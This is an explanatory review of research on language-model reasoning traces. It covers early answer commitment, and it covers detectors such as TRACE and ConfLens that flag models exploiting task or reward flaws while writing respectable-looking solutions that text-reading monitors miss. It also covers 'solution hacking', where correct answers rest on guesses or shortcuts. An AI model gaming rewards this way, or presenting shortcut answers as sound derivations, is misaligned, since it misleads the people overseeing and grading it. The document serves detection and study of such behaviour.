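Easy questions can't fully explain why answers settle early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) discarded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and answers still settled well before the end. Typically a single sentence settled the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the largest jump in confidence was 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, so its timing depended more on the model than on the task.

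In those cases the model did need the steps before the jump, but it kept writing after it had finished. Scalena and colleagues tested this by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems. When they corrupted a fifth of the numbers before the jump, 61% of answers survived, compared with 95% when they corrupted a fifth of those after it. When they corrupted half, the figures were 27% and 72%.

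The comparison is a little unfair. When the later numbers were wrong, the model still had the intact earlier part, but when the earlier numbers were wrong, the researchers had removed the later part. If corrupting the later part changed 28% of answers, that part affects the answer more than the paper's term for it, "epiphenomenal", suggests.

A model can also commit early to a wrong answer. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model that answers questions about images had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of the trace in 33.8% of its errors, and it continued reasoning without reconsidering. The later text was useless for a different reason from the text about the "New World Order", although a plot of confidence over time could look much the same in both cases.

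### Detecting shortcuts from early answers

Researchers nevertheless use early commitment to detect models that get credit by exploiting a flaw in their task or training and then write a respectable solution. A monitor that only reads the text may find nothing wrong with it.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, reasoned that exploiting a flaw usually takes less effort than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, cuts a reasoning trace at several points, makes the model answer at each, and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace used. This area is small when a model needs its reasoning, because the reward stays low until near the end, and larger when a model has a shortcut and gets the reward early. TRACE flags scores above the same model's average before training, so it doesn't need examples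 of cheating.

To test TRACE, the researchers deliberately trained models in flawed settings and labelled a response as a shortcut if it earned the reward only while the flaw was present. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of shortcuts that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. In one comparison with a small Qwen model, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on mathematics and 0.6 on code, while language models that read the full traces scored about 0.7 on mathematics and less than 0.1 on code.

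TRACE needs repeated sampling and a way to compute the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid both. After each step they force the model to the brink of answering and measure the entropy of its next token. Low entropy means that the model has committed itself, and their method, ConfLens, flags traces in which this happens early. The table shows F1 for Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-4o as the reader:

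| Task and source of the shortcut | Reading the text | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, open hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| mathematics, hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| mathematics, flawed reward | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| code, open hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| code, hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| code, flawed reward | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens took about a third of a second per mathematics problem, and TRACE took almost four seconds. If half the traces were shortcuts, a detector that flagged every trace would have an F1 score of 0.67. By that standard, none of the methods did well on code with an open hint.

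Zhang and colleagues also tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each step, which amounts to measuring informativeness about the gold label. When a hidden hint gave the correct answer, this measure ranked shortcuts above ordinary traces 94.7% of the time. With a flawed reward, which could favour wrong answers, that fell to 10.0%, far worse than chance. Asking the model whether its answer would pass did no better than chance in any of the mathematics settings.

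These tests partly rule out the possibility that the model simply found the question easy, because a response counted as a shortcut only if it failed once the flaw was gone. They are weaker evidence about honest answers, since both teams used challenging mathematics problems. In a normal mixture of questions, many honest answers to easy ones would also settle early and could be wrongly flagged. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) adds a more general difficulty. Traces with similar entropy at each stage and similar final accuracy can still move between candidate answers in quite different ways, which a summary of confidence alone does not distinguish.

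### Right answers by unsound methods

None of these interventions tests whether the steps are good. A model can depend on every line of a bad argument and still get the right answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for such cases in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They use the term "solution hacking" for a solution that reaches the correct answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula, generalizing from a few cases, or recalling a likely answer and checking only that it fits.

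Whether a technique is legitimate depends on its role in the solution. For example, trying out candidates is fine if the solution covers all of them, but it is a hack if the model stops at the first one that fits when others might fit too.

Specialists with doctorates judged 300 solutions without knowing which model had written them or what the automatic detector had decided. They classed 35.2% as hacked, though the sample had been chosen to include many suspicious solutions. Ren and colleagues then used a panel of language models to judge thousands more. The panel classed as hacked 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Weaker models account for part of the rise. For the strongest current model in each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

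The share of correct answers that the panel classed as hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both at about 21%. A score based only on whether the solution leads to the correct answer would give all of these hacked answers full marks.

The exact rates are uncertain. The panel agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time, missing 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in the specialists' sample. But at those error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacked. The very low rate on textbook problems suggests that the panel makes fewer false alarms there, so its error rates seem to vary with the material.

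The definition also covers two different faults. In the paper's main example, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested numbers nearby, and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The argument is still sound, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so no other answer is possible once the product matches. Recalling a chemical compound and checking that it fits one observation is a worse fault, because other compounds might fit as well.

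Ren and colleagues also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of correct answers that the panel accepted as properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. By these figures, about three-fifths of the lost accuracy came from hacked solutions. The rest came from valid ones, so the instruction also kept the models from solving some problems they could otherwise solve.

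Some of the hacked solutions included openly stated guesses. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer and checking it. That sentence may accurately report what the model did, and a reader can easily get the model's answer from the text around it, but the bet gives the reader no reason to believe the answer.
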